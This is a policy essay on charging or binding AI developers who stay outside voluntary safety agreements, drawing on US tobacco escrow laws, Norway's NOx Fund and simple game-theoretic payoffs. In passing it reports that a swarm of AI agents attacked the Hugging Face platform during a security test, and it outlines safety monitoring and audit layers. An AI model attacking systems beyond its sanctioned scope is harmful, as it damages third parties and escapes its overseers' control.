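# Levies and binding obligations on AI developers who stay outside a voluntary safety agreement

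## Why some AI developers stay outside safety agreements

A voluntary safety agreement is a set of safety commitments that AI developers can legally decline to sign. Companies that sign are members, and companies that sell in the same market without signing are outsiders. Members usually have to test models for longer, hold back releases, pay outside auditors, or train new models more slowly. Outsiders skip these steps and can sell sooner or at lower prices. Governments have faced the same problem in other industries, especially US tobacco, and have responded with charges and rules that apply to companies that never signed. Whether such measures could work on AI developers depends first on what developers have agreed to so far and what a company gains by declining.

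### The US arrangements of 2026

By the end of September 2026 the United States had two voluntary safety agreements for AI developers. The older one began in June, when President Trump ordered officials to create a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. On August 4 the White House presented the resulting agreement to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration had no plans to publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer may give the government a model that is nearly ready to launch for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the agreement covers, using benchmarks that the government may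 classify.

The framework reportedly covers closed-source models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run them, appear to fall outside it. The framework therefore seems to exclude the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It is unclear who gains from this gap. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders face fewer hurdles, but some developers of open models fear that customers will switch to closed models endorsed by the government.

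The second agreement is public and fits on one page. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists attendees who did not sign, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

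Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes four layers of control that each company should set up under the Accord. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The signers also promised to meet regularly and write standards, which could later be written into law.

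Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no certification. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign deals for security risks, examines the wording. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. According to the former negotiator, a government lawyer would strike both words from a real mitigation agreement because nobody can ever show that a company broke a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

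An agreement that signers can ignore without penalty gives a company little reason to stay out. Outsiders become a problem once membership requires companies to give something up.

### Amodei's case for going further

Amodei had asked AI companies to make a sacrifice 17 days before the Accord. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) argued that they must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for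 researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have; Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Under one such limit, described in the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must pass set alignment tests before its developer goes any further. Companies might also cap training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. Rivals who agree on such limits run an antitrust risk, so Amodei wanted government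 mediation or waivers. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on plainly dangerous uses and perhaps reaching a full pause.

Dario Amodei wrote that the best method is to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing itself. Such legislation would bind every frontier company. A levy on outsiders is milder, because a company can still decline to join the agreement and pay the levy.

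The American Conservative called the plan a cartel that would load newcomers with costs only rich incumbents can bear. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few powerful labs in one country would write the rules for everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacked the comparison with banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. He argued that those supervisors matter because they are backed by serious government penalties, while METR has no such backing. Of these objections, Karpf's is the most relevant to designing a levy, and it applies to members as much as to outsiders.

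### Free riding in a market of two

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared. But a company that slows down while a rival speeds up risks falling behind, so backing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that safety staff feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

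In an example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, each earn $100 million a year when neither takes safety measures. Joining the agreement costs a company $20 million in testing and delay. If only one joins, it loses customers worth $15 million in profit to the other. Each company that joins also makes a scandal or disaster less likely, which is worth $12 million to each of the two companies, whether or not both have joined.

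| Annual profit, $ million | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A 104, B 104 | A 77, B 127 |
| **A stays out** | A 127, B 77 | A 100, B 100 |

If A joins, B earns $127 million by staying out and $104 million by joining. If A stays out, B earns $100 million by staying out and $77 million by joining. Either way, B is $23 million better off outside, and the same goes for A. Both therefore stay out and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $104 million if both joined. Economists call this free riding, where the outsider gains from the other's restraint without bearing its cost.

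A company joins when the charge on outsiders, plus the benefits it forgoes by staying out, exceeds the cost of membership. In this example, membership costs $35 million, made up of $20 million in testing and delay and $15 million in lost customers. By staying out, the company forgoes the $12 million that its own restraint is worth to it, so the charge must exceed the $23 million difference. The $12 million it gains from the other company's restraint doesn't affect the decision, because it gets that whether or not it joins.

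The gap widens as the number of companies grows. Suppose ten equal firms share the market and each one's restraint does only a fifth as much for the industry's safety as before. The benefit forgone falls to $2.4 million and, if nothing else changes, the necessary charge rises to nearly $33 million. Weak collection also raises the charge needed. If the government collects from outsiders only half the time, a charge of $23 million deters as much as an $11.5 million charge that is always collected.

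### What goes into the sum for AI developers

Few figures are available for the cost of membership. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, part of one step of Amodei's plan will cost Anthropic $200 million a year. A small lab would presumably need a smaller team, but would probably spend a larger share of its sales on it.

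A levy on units sold may be too small to persuade a developer with low sales to join a safety agreement. AI providers usually bill by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. At a levy of $2.30 per million tokens, an outsider that sells 10 trillion tokens a year owes $23 million, while one that sells a tenth as much owes $2.3 million. If employing its own evaluators would cost the smaller developer more than that, it saves money by paying the levy and staying out. A company can train a dangerous model before it has sold much, so the weak incentive could matter even if the smallest sellers don't pose the largest risks.

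A scheme can charge outsiders less if its members receive benefits that outsiders don't. Government approval could be one such benefit, if the developers of open models are right about their customers. Easier recruitment may be another. Amodei writes that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few hires have done so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect is real but notes that a company has to race at the front to exert it fully, which pushes its rivals to race too.

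Penalties for members who break a safety agreement make signing less attractive if outsiders face no penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a game in which developers may promise each other to play safe in every round. A player who promises and then cheats is slowed down by the other player or by an outside institution. A player who never promised goes unpunished for unsafe play, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behaviour. The game partly addresses this problem by making promises binding only if all parties make them, so a player who refuses cannot exploit the other's restraint. In an industry of ten developers, however, the same rule would let one refusal void the agreement.

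The industry may also not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If a single careless company were enough to cause the disaster in the example, restraint would be worth something, perhaps $40 million to each company, only if both practised it. Each would then earn $120 million if both joined, while a lone outsider would earn $115 million and a lone member $65 million. Neither would have a reason to leave an agreement that both had joined, but neither would want to join alone. The companies would need proof of each other's conduct more than a levy, and embedded evaluators could supply it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that calls this situation "Trust" and separates it from "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The speed with which Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei is consistent with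 "Trust", but equally consistent with talk that commits them to nothing.

### How large the penalty must be

The standard result on how large a penalty must be comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, models 15 regions that can each choose to join a club whose members keep to a minimum carbon price. Members put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, Nordhaus found no stable coalition that made more than minimal emissions cuts. With a target price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in most regions. At $100 per ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not bring in every region.

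A penalty can work even if it is much smaller than the harm outsiders do, as long as it exceeds what each outsider saves by staying out. The more an agreement demands, the larger the penalty has to be. A levy that would bring most developers into an agreement on audits might bring very few into an agreement on pacing. Nordhaus chose a flat tariff on all goods over one tied to their carbon content because it is simpler to run. The designer of an AI levy faces a similar choice between charging all of an outsider's sales and charging only the risky part.

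Later simulations used tariffs that rise as a country's effort falls, so a country unwilling to make the full effort still has a reason to do more. In *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an entry in a competition on climate negotiation, countries form clubs at different levels of effort, and a club at level 9 charges a country at level 7 a tariff of at least 3. The version with the best balance of economic and climate results let defecting countries drop their club's level of effort. The version without that option did better for the climate.

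Tariffs work because countries trade with each other, but an AI developer that sells nothing in the country that charges the levy pays nothing. A government's own programme may not sell anything at all. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) lists among its open problems that national AI programmes in the US and China could bypass a voluntary regulator.

However, foreign outsiders may gain less from American restraint than the two-firm example implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. If US labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The revenue that US companies gave up would not necessarily go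 to China either. Limits on computing power, by contrast, would reduce the US lead.

### Four ways to bind outsiders

Governments have used four main instruments against companies that stay outside an agreement. A per-unit charge applies to everything an outsider sells. Cigarette makers outside the 1998 settlement between US states and the tobacco industry, for example, must put money in escrow for each cigarette they sell. A tax with an exemption applies to a whole industry but wholly or partly exempts companies that sign an agreement. A default rule legally binds any company that has not made its own agreement, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models supplements legal duties that apply to signers and non-signers alike. A contingent settlement payment shrinks when outsiders take market share from members, which gives the government receiving the money a financial reason to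 pursue the outsiders.

The Accord uses none of these, and Nolan's account of the August framework mentions no charge on a developer that declines to take part.

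## Charging outsiders per unit sold: the tobacco escrow laws

Cigarette makers outside the 1998 tobacco settlement may keep selling, but since 1999 they have had to deposit money in escrow for each cigarette they sell. The money is held for 25 years. A badly written refund clause let some of these companies recover nearly everything they deposited, and the states took years to fix it.

### From lawsuits to a settlement

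In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued the large tobacco companies for the money the state had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By the summer of 1997 forty states had sued. The two sides first tried to settle through an act of Congress. According to Hering (2018), in *Tobacco*, a chapter in the handbook of the National Association of Attorneys General, they proposed that the companies make payments then worth $368 billion over 25 years in return for immunity from class actions and a $5 billion yearly cap on what individual smokers could win. Congress raised the payments to $516 billion and removed the immunity. The companies withdrew and the bill failed.

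Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately with the tobacco companies for a total of $36.8 billion. The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard on November 23, 1998. Nobody knows who would have won in court. In their critical economic assessment of the deal, *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch (2010) point out that no state trial had reached a verdict and that the companies had until then never paid out on a smoker's individual claim.

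The companies agreed to pay the states every year in perpetuity, about $206 billion over the first 25 years. They gave up billboards, public transport adverts, cartoons in advertising, paid placement in films and most brand sponsorship, and accepted limits on lobbying. In return, the states dropped their claims for the cost of treating smokers. They can spend the money as they like, and put 3.5% of it into tobacco control from 2000 to 2005.

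The members' total payment falls when they sell fewer cigarettes, so it works like a sales tax, which Viscusi and Hersch put at about 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007. The states divide the total according to fixed percentages, called allocable shares, which don't depend on how many cigarettes each state's smokers buy. Missouri's share is 2.27%, and California and New York each have about 12.76%. Viscusi and Hersch attribute the shares to political bargaining, since New York had 15.2% of the relevant medical costs and California only 8.6%.

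A cigarette maker that had not signed could now undercut the members by about 33 cents a pack, and could still advertise on billboards. The negotiators had anticipated this and attached a model statute for each state to pass. A state that failed to pass and enforce it risked a cut in its settlement money if outsiders gained market share. All the settling states adopted it, as the Tenth Circuit noted in *KT&G Corp., et al v. Attorney General-OK* (2008), where two outsiders challenged a later change to the law.

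### Join or deposit

The model statute, reproduced in the California Attorney General's *Exhibits A-U*, requires every manufacturer whose cigarettes reach consumers in the state either to join the Master Settlement Agreement and pay what members pay, or to make an escrow deposit for each cigarette it sells there. Lawyers call a company that chooses escrow a non-participating manufacturer. A foreign manufacturer that sells through an importer is still covered. If the manufacturer never meant its cigarettes for the US market, the first buyer who resells them in the US owes the deposit instead.

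The rates rise in steps:

| Year of sale | Deposit per cigarette, before inflation | Per pack of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.0094241 | 18.8 cents |
| 2000 | $0.0104712 | 20.9 cents |
| 2001–2002 | $0.0136125 | 27.2 cents |
| 2003–2006 | $0.0167539 | 33.5 cents |
| 2007 onwards | $0.0188482 | 37.7 cents |

Each year the state raises the charge by inflation or 3%, whichever is greater, and the increases compound. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Non-Participating Tobacco Manufacturer's Certificate of Compliance with Yearly Escrow Payment Requirement*, the form for sales in 2025, adds an estimated 144.4% to the base rate, bringing it to about 4.6 cents a cigarette, or 92 cents a pack. The 3% minimum alone would have more than doubled the charge by then, and when inflation was below 3%, it raised the charge in real terms without any legislature voting for the increase.

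An outsider that sold cigarettes in one of these states during 2003 had to deposit $0.0167539 per cigarette, plus the inflation adjustment, by April 15, 2004. The state counts the cigarettes through its excise tax, because wholesalers must put a tax stamp on every pack. The deposit goes into an account at a bank that has at least $1 billion in assets and no ties to the company. The bank pays the company the interest as it accrues, but the principal can leave the account in only three ways. It can pay a judgment or settlement if the state sues the company over the kind of claim that members have settled. Any excess over what the company would have paid as a member goes back to the company early. The rest goes back 25 years after the deposit, so the first deposits, for sales in 1999, came due for return in April 2025.

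A company that misses its escrow deposit has 15 days to make it. A court can also fine the company up to 5% of the missing amount per day, to a maximum of 100%. For a knowing violation, the limits rise to 15% per day and 300% in total, and after a second knowing violation the court can ban the company from selling in the state for up to two years.

The states counted cigarettes by their tax stamps, so they didn't need to build a new counting system, but the method still left room for dispute. In *State ex rel. Edmondson v. Grand River Enterprises Six Nations, Ltd* (Tobacco Control Laws), an Oklahoma court had to decide when a cigarette counts as sold. Wholesalers pay the tax when they buy the stamps, but a loose stamp could end up on any brand. The court ruled that the deposit is due only for packs to which a wholesaler has attached a stamp. AI output carries no stamp and isn't counted for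 any existing tax, so a levy on tokens would first need a way to count them.

### Why the states chose a deposit

The states had sued the big companies over decades of alleged deception. They had no such case against most outsiders, some of which did not yet exist, so a plain fine would have been hard to justify. According to the findings at the start of the model statute, the deposit is needed because smoking-related disease usually appears many years after a person starts to smoke. A company could sell cheap cigarettes for a few years, distribute the profits and have nothing left by the time a state could sue. The deposit keeps some of the money available for the state to recover.

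Requiring a deposit is a sensible way to deal with harm that appears late and is caused by companies that may not last, and a small AI developer could fit both conditions. The government also doesn't have to prove anything before requiring the deposit, since it can keep the money only after it wins a case or reaches a settlement.

The deposit was also meant to offset the cost of membership. The Master Settlement Agreement asks each state for a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" of being a member. The drafters therefore based the deposit on what members pay rather than on an estimate of what a given outsider might one day owe. For 2003 to 2006 it was 33.5 cents a pack, almost exactly the 33 cents that Viscusi and Hersch calculate for members.

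States get no money from the deposits unless they sue and win. In *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute*, written in October 1999 to help states decide whether to pass the law, the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed out that the statute would bring in no new money directly. Even if an outsider joined, the members would owe the same total, split among one more company. North Dakota has since added another way for the state to get the deposits. Under the version of its law on Counsel Stack, a company may permanently sign its deposits over to the state, which then counts them dollar for dollar against any later judgment.

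### What a company got for joining

A company that joined the settlement paid roughly as much per cigarette as an outsider put in escrow, but could not get the money back, and it also accepted the advertising limits. In return, the states released it from their past and future claims over the cost of treating smokers. An outsider could still be sued, and the model statute does not limit what the states could recover to the amount in escrow.

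By the end of March 1999, seventeen smaller manufacturers had signed the settlement. Japan Tobacco was among the first, and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids noted that it signed before any deposit law applied to it. The group attributed this to the protection from lawsuits. That may be right, but companies that signed within 90 days also received an exemption from payments on their existing market share, which would have been reason enough to sign. Membership kept growing after that window closed. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* reports that about 41 companies have joined the original four since 1998.

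The release was narrower than the big companies had hoped. It did not cover individual smokers' lawsuits, class actions or punitive damages, and juries began awarding much larger sums once the settlement had made billions seem normal. One jury awarded a single smoker $28 billion in punitive damages, before appeals. The release's limits are still in dispute. In November 2026, Tobacco Reporter's *Maryland Court Rules Tobacco Companies Can’t Offset Litter Lawsuit* reported that a Baltimore court had found the settlement did not cover the city's claims over discarded cigarette filters, so the companies can't deduct any damages they owe the city from their payments to Maryland. The state's attorney general called it the first ruling in the country on whether the settlement covers local environmental claims.

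The release from legal claims was presumably worth less to a newcomer than to Philip Morris, because a newcomer had no past conduct to be sued over. The offer also depended on the lawsuits that forty states had already filed. A government that wanted to attract AI developers this way would need claims against them that they took seriously, and it would have to decide which future harms it was willing to give up the right to sue over.

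### What a dollar in escrow costs

An outsider gets its deposit back with interest, so depositing costs it less than paying costs a member. How much less depends on what the outsider could have done with the money.

Suppose the company's capital costs it 10% a year and the escrow account pays 4%. Each dollar in the account then loses the company six cents a year for 25 years. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of one dollar a year for 25 years is worth $9.08 today, so six cents a year is worth about 54 cents. The general formula, with *r* for the cost of capital and *i* for the interest rate, is

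cost per dollar = (*r* − *i*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−25] / *r*

Adding up what the company receives gives the same answer. The interest is worth 36 cents today and the dollar returned after 25 years is worth 9 cents, so the company has handed over a dollar for something worth 46 cents.

Members, by contrast, bear the full cost of each dollar they pay. In 2003 members bore 33.5 cents a pack before inflation, and outsiders about 18 cents. The deposit law therefore left outsiders with an advantage of about 15 cents a pack, and they could also advertise more freely. On these assumptions, the law never came close to fully offsetting the members' disadvantage.

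The loss depends heavily on a company's cost of capital. With escrow interest still at 4%, a company that can raise money at 6% loses only 26 cents on the dollar, while one whose investors expect 20%, as a start-up's might, loses 79 cents. The deposit therefore burdens young, risky companies most and large, well-financed ones least. That is arguably appropriate if the aim is to make sure companies can pay for harm later, but it is a weakness if the aim is to bring the biggest outsiders into an agreement.

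The risk of losing a lawsuit adds little to the cost. If the company knew that a state would take the whole deposit at the end of the 25 years, the cost would rise by 9 cents to 64 cents. With a judgment after ten years, the cost would be about 75 cents.

In the earlier two-company example, a charge had to exceed $23 million a year to make joining worthwhile. If the charge is a deposit, it would have to be about $42 million a year to cost an outsider $23 million. The tobacco states could not have made up the difference simply by raising their rates, because the refund clause returns anything above what a member would have paid.

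Escrow may be harder on a company that is short of cash, because it has to find the full deposit each year and the locked sum keeps growing. An outsider that sold 100 million cigarettes every year at the 2003 rate would have about $42 million in escrow after 25 years, ignoring inflation. After that, it would get an old deposit back each year as it made a new one, but because the rate rises by at least 3% a year, the new deposit would be more than twice as large.

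### The refund that undid the charge

These costs assume that the money stays in the account. For several years, much of it didn't.

The early refund was meant to ensure that no outsider had more money locked up than it would have paid as a member. But the original statute compared the company's deposit, which depended on its cigarette sales in that state, with the state's allocable share of what the company would have paid as a member on its nationwide sales.

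For a company that sells nationwide, the two amounts match. Suppose it sells 5 billion cigarettes nationally, 100 million of them in a state with a 2% share. At the 2003 rate, it deposits $1.675 million in that state. As a member it would have paid $83.8 million nationally, and 2% of that is also $1.675 million, so there is no excess to refund.

If the company sells only the 100 million cigarettes in that one state, it deposits the same $1.675 million. As a member it would have paid $1.675 million in total, and the state's 2% share of that is $33,500. The law treats the rest of the deposit as excess, so the company recovers about $1.64 million, leaving less than a cent a pack in escrow.

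The refund was bigger in states with smaller shares, as the figures for a company with the same sales in a single state show:

| State | Allocable share | Refund on $1,675,390 | Left in escrow | Left per pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12.76% | $1,461,544 | $213,846 | 4.3 cents |
| Missouri | 2.27% | $1,637,282 | $38,108 | 0.8 cents |
| Kansas | 0.83% | $1,661,423 | $13,967 | 0.3 cents |
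| Wyoming | 0.25% | $1,671,229 | $4,161 | 0.1 cents |

An outsider could recover most of its deposits even if it sold in several states. If it spread its sales evenly over four states, each with an allocable share of 2%, it would recover 92% of its deposits. The fraction refunded in any state is one minus the ratio of the state's allocable share to the share of the company's national sales made there.

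Hering calls the loophole unforeseen, and the Tenth Circuit also thought the refund clause assumed national sales. Several outsiders noticed the gap and concentrated their sales in a few states. The clearest sign of the loophole's value to them is that Xcaliber, an Oklahoma cigarette maker that started up in 2001, and the Korean company KT&G sued only over the amendment that closed it, not over the settlement or the original escrow law. They told the trial court that the price difference under the old rules had been small enough to survive, but that with the amendment "they're putting us out of business." The appeal judges observed that the settlement and the original law together had created the niche in which both companies did well.

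Under the amendment, an outsider gets back only the amount by which its deposit exceeds what it would have paid as a member on the same cigarettes in the same state. Since the two rates are almost equal, it gets little or nothing back early. The loophole had been open roughly long enough for a company to build a business on it when Oklahoma's version took effect in January 2005 and Kansas enacted its own that year.

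The outsiders correctly complained that the amended law let a state hold more of their money than it would have received if they had joined, because a member's payments are spread over all the settling states. The court considered this irrelevant, since what matters to a company is the total it has to pay, and upheld the amendment.

By January 2012 Missouri was the only settling state that still gave the refund. Bills to repeal it had narrowly failed in 2002 and 2006, and a coalition of small wholesalers and retailers defeated another in 2011, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Allocable Share Legislation Introduced in Missouri* (2012). The attorney general's office spent more than a decade asking the legislature for repeal. In February 2016 it negotiated a deal in which the big companies would give back about $50 million that Missouri had lost in a dispute over its enforcement of the escrow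 law, if the legislature repealed the refund. Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016) records that the bill never passed its first chamber. Flatland's *Missouri Settles Tobacco Case* had quoted sceptics who expected it to fail, including the head of a convenience store association that usually sides with the small tobacco companies. The copy of the state's code in LegalFix's *Section 196.1003 Requirements* (2019) still dates the escrow section to July 1, 1999.

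Tobacco Law Blog argued that Missouri's position was lawful because the state had promised to enforce the original statute but had not promised to amend it. The settlement's drafters had fixed the wording of the model law in advance and rewarded states for passing it unchanged, so when the wording turned out to be wrong, each legislature had to be persuaded separately to change it. By then, the refund had given retailers and small manufacturers in Missouri a reason to defend the original wording.

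The same mismatch could easily appear in an AI scheme. If several governments shared the members' payments by fixed percentages and offered outsiders a refund like the one in the tobacco laws, a developer could sell all its tokens in one small country and recover nearly the whole charge. To prevent this, governments would have to calculate the charge and the refund from the same sales.

### Charging companies for harm they had not caused

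Viscusi and Hersch think the deposit laws are unfair to newcomers. A company that began selling cigarettes after 1998 cannot have taken part in the deception that the states alleged, yet it owes the same amount per pack as the companies the states sued. Even a company that invented a completely safe cigarette would have to pay. Payments don't depend on past sales, although those sales drove the medical costs in the lawsuits. Viscusi and Hersch attribute this to the negotiations, which included the big manufacturers but not future competitors or smokers, and which produced a "competitive shield" for the members. They mention one small firm, Carolina Tobacco Company, that considered the payments a threat to its profits.

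The states' answer is that the deposit does not punish anyone for the past. An outsider's cigarettes will make people ill too, some of those people will be on Medicaid, and the state wants to be able to collect if a court one day finds the company at fault. Otherwise the company gets everything back. In a footnote Viscusi and Hersch suggest that a newcomer might recover its deposits after 25 years if it could show that it had done no wrong in all that time. The statute is more generous than that. The company has to prove nothing, and the money returns unless the state has obtained a judgment or a settlement. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Tobacco Non-Participating Manufacturer NPM Issues* page also makes the return sound harder than it is, since it speaks of money coming back if nobody files a suit.)

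The Tenth Circuit added that an outsider was no worse off than a member. Each put up about two cents a cigarette at the time, and the outsider kept its freedom to advertise and lobby.

I think this answers the complaint about past wrongs, but it doesn't explain the size of the deposit. Security for a future judgment should depend on how likely the judgment is. Suppose a careful newcomer had a one in ten chance of losing its whole deposit at the end of the 25 years. The expected loss would be worth less than one cent today per dollar deposited, but insuring the state against it would cost the company 54 cents. One in ten may also be too high, because a state would have to show wrongful conduct as well as medical costs, and no state had ever done so at trial.

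Viscusi has gone further and disputed that smoking costs governments anything on balance. He estimated that in 1995 smokers' shorter lives saved so much in pensions and nursing care that each pack saved the country a net 32 cents. Mississippi told the court in its own case that crediting the companies with savings from early deaths was "utterly repugnant to a civilized society", and the states counted only what they spent on treatment. Every case settled, so no court had to choose between the two methods.

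The deposit makes more sense as a way to level costs than as security for future lawsuits, and the settlement agreement itself describes the law that way. Levelling costs is a legitimate aim, and at least the state legislatures voted on the deposit laws, which they never did on the settlement. But that aim needs its own justification, and describing the deposit as security obscures the question of whether the outsider's share is right.

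An AI levy would be easier to defend against this objection if it covered only the risk from models an outsider releases after the levy begins. Members of a safety agreement would be running tests and delaying releases at their own expense, while an outsider that skips the tests chooses to add to the danger. The objection would apply again if the levy charged a developer of small, harmless models at the same rate as one whose models can break into other systems, which would be like charging for the safe cigarette.

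## Taxing everyone and exempting those who join

The tobacco deposit falls only on companies outside the settlement. A government can instead tax every company in an industry and exempt those that join an agreement from some or all of the tax. Norway, Britain and Australia have each set up schemes of this kind.

Suppose a company outside the agreement pays a rate *t* on a base *B*, such as its emissions or its sales, while a member pays a lower rate *m*. If membership costs the company *C* a year once it has counted the benefits, it joins when

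(*t* − *m*) × *B* > *C*

This is the condition from the two-company example, with a tax saving in place of a charge. The government sets the two tax rates and, through the agreement's demands, largely sets *C* as well. It can therefore achieve high membership by widening the gap between the rates or by asking very little of members, so high membership alone is weak evidence that a scheme works.

### Norway's tax on nitrogen oxides

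Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are gases from engines and furnaces that cause smog and acid rain. Norway began taxing them in 2007 at 15 kroner (NOK) per kilogram. It had promised under the Gothenburg Protocol, an international air pollution treaty, to bring its emissions below a ceiling by 2010. The tax covers domestic shipping and fishing, aviation, railways, land-based industry, and offshore oil and gas, according to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors state aid in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

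In 2008, fifteen business organisations signed an agreement with the Ministry of the Environment. They promised that the companies joining the agreement would together cut emissions by a set amount, and the state exempted those companies from the whole tax. Members instead pay into the Business Sector's NOx Fund, which the organisations run and which returns the money as grants for cleaner equipment.

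The Fund charged its members far less than the tax. According to Johnsen (2013), in *The Norwegian NOx Fund*, a presentation by the Fund's head, companies outside the Fund paid €2.25 per kilogram, while members paid €1.50 in oil and gas production and €0.50 in shipping and other industries. The 709 members accounted for 92% of all taxed emissions. By 2016 the Fund had 861 members, according to Johnsen (2016), in *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund*. The tax had reached NOK 19 per kilogram, while members paid NOK 11 in oil and gas and NOK 4 in other industries.

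The declaration that companies sign on joining, published by the NOx Fund (2017), also commits each one to report its emissions, draw up an action plan, carry out measures on its own equipment and keep running any equipment that the Fund paid for. If a member doesn't pay, the certificate it received on joining is legal ground for seizing its property. Under the guidance from the NOx Fund (2020), a member's action plan must list every technically feasible measure, and the member must carry out any that is cost-effective with the Fund's support or give a sound reason for not doing so. A measure counts as cost-effective if the value of the emissions it avoids, plus three years of savings on the tax, covers its cost.

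The grants matter because a low rate gives a company little reason to cut. Take a ferry operator that could fit a catalytic converter for NOK 10 million and emit 80 tonnes less each year (the figures are invented). At the 2016 tax rate the converter saves NOK 1.52 million a year and pays for itself in about six and a half years. At the members' rate it saves NOK 320,000 a year and takes 31 years. To bring the payback time down to what it would be under the tax, the Fund has to contribute NOK 7.9 million, or 79% of the cost. In general, the share is

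1 − *m*/*t*

For oil and gas, where members paid NOK 11, it is 42%. The Fund can afford such large grants because it collects NOK 4 on every kilogram emitted, including the great majority that nobody is about to cut.

Johnsen put the Fund's income in 2016 at about NOK 650 million a year. If the same emissions had been taxed, the treasury would have received between NOK 1.1 billion and NOK 3.1 billion, depending on how much of the total came from oil and gas. The state gave up that revenue in exchange for a promise about the tonnage of emissions.

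AirClim's *Cutting NOx emissions* projected that the Fund would meet its first promise, a cut of 30,000 tonnes, by the end of 2011, but only after the promise was revised down because better data showed that earlier estimates of ships' emissions had been too high. That was also a year too late for the treaty, and Norway missed its 2010 ceiling of 156,000 tonnes. *The operation of the Norwegian NOX Fund and its inspiration* reports that Norway reached its next target, for 2020, in 2016.

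It is hard to say how much of this the Fund achieved, because ship engines were improving anyway. It is also hard to tell whether the scheme worked better than a plain tax. The agreement covered 92% of taxed emissions, so there was no comparable group of companies paying the tax.

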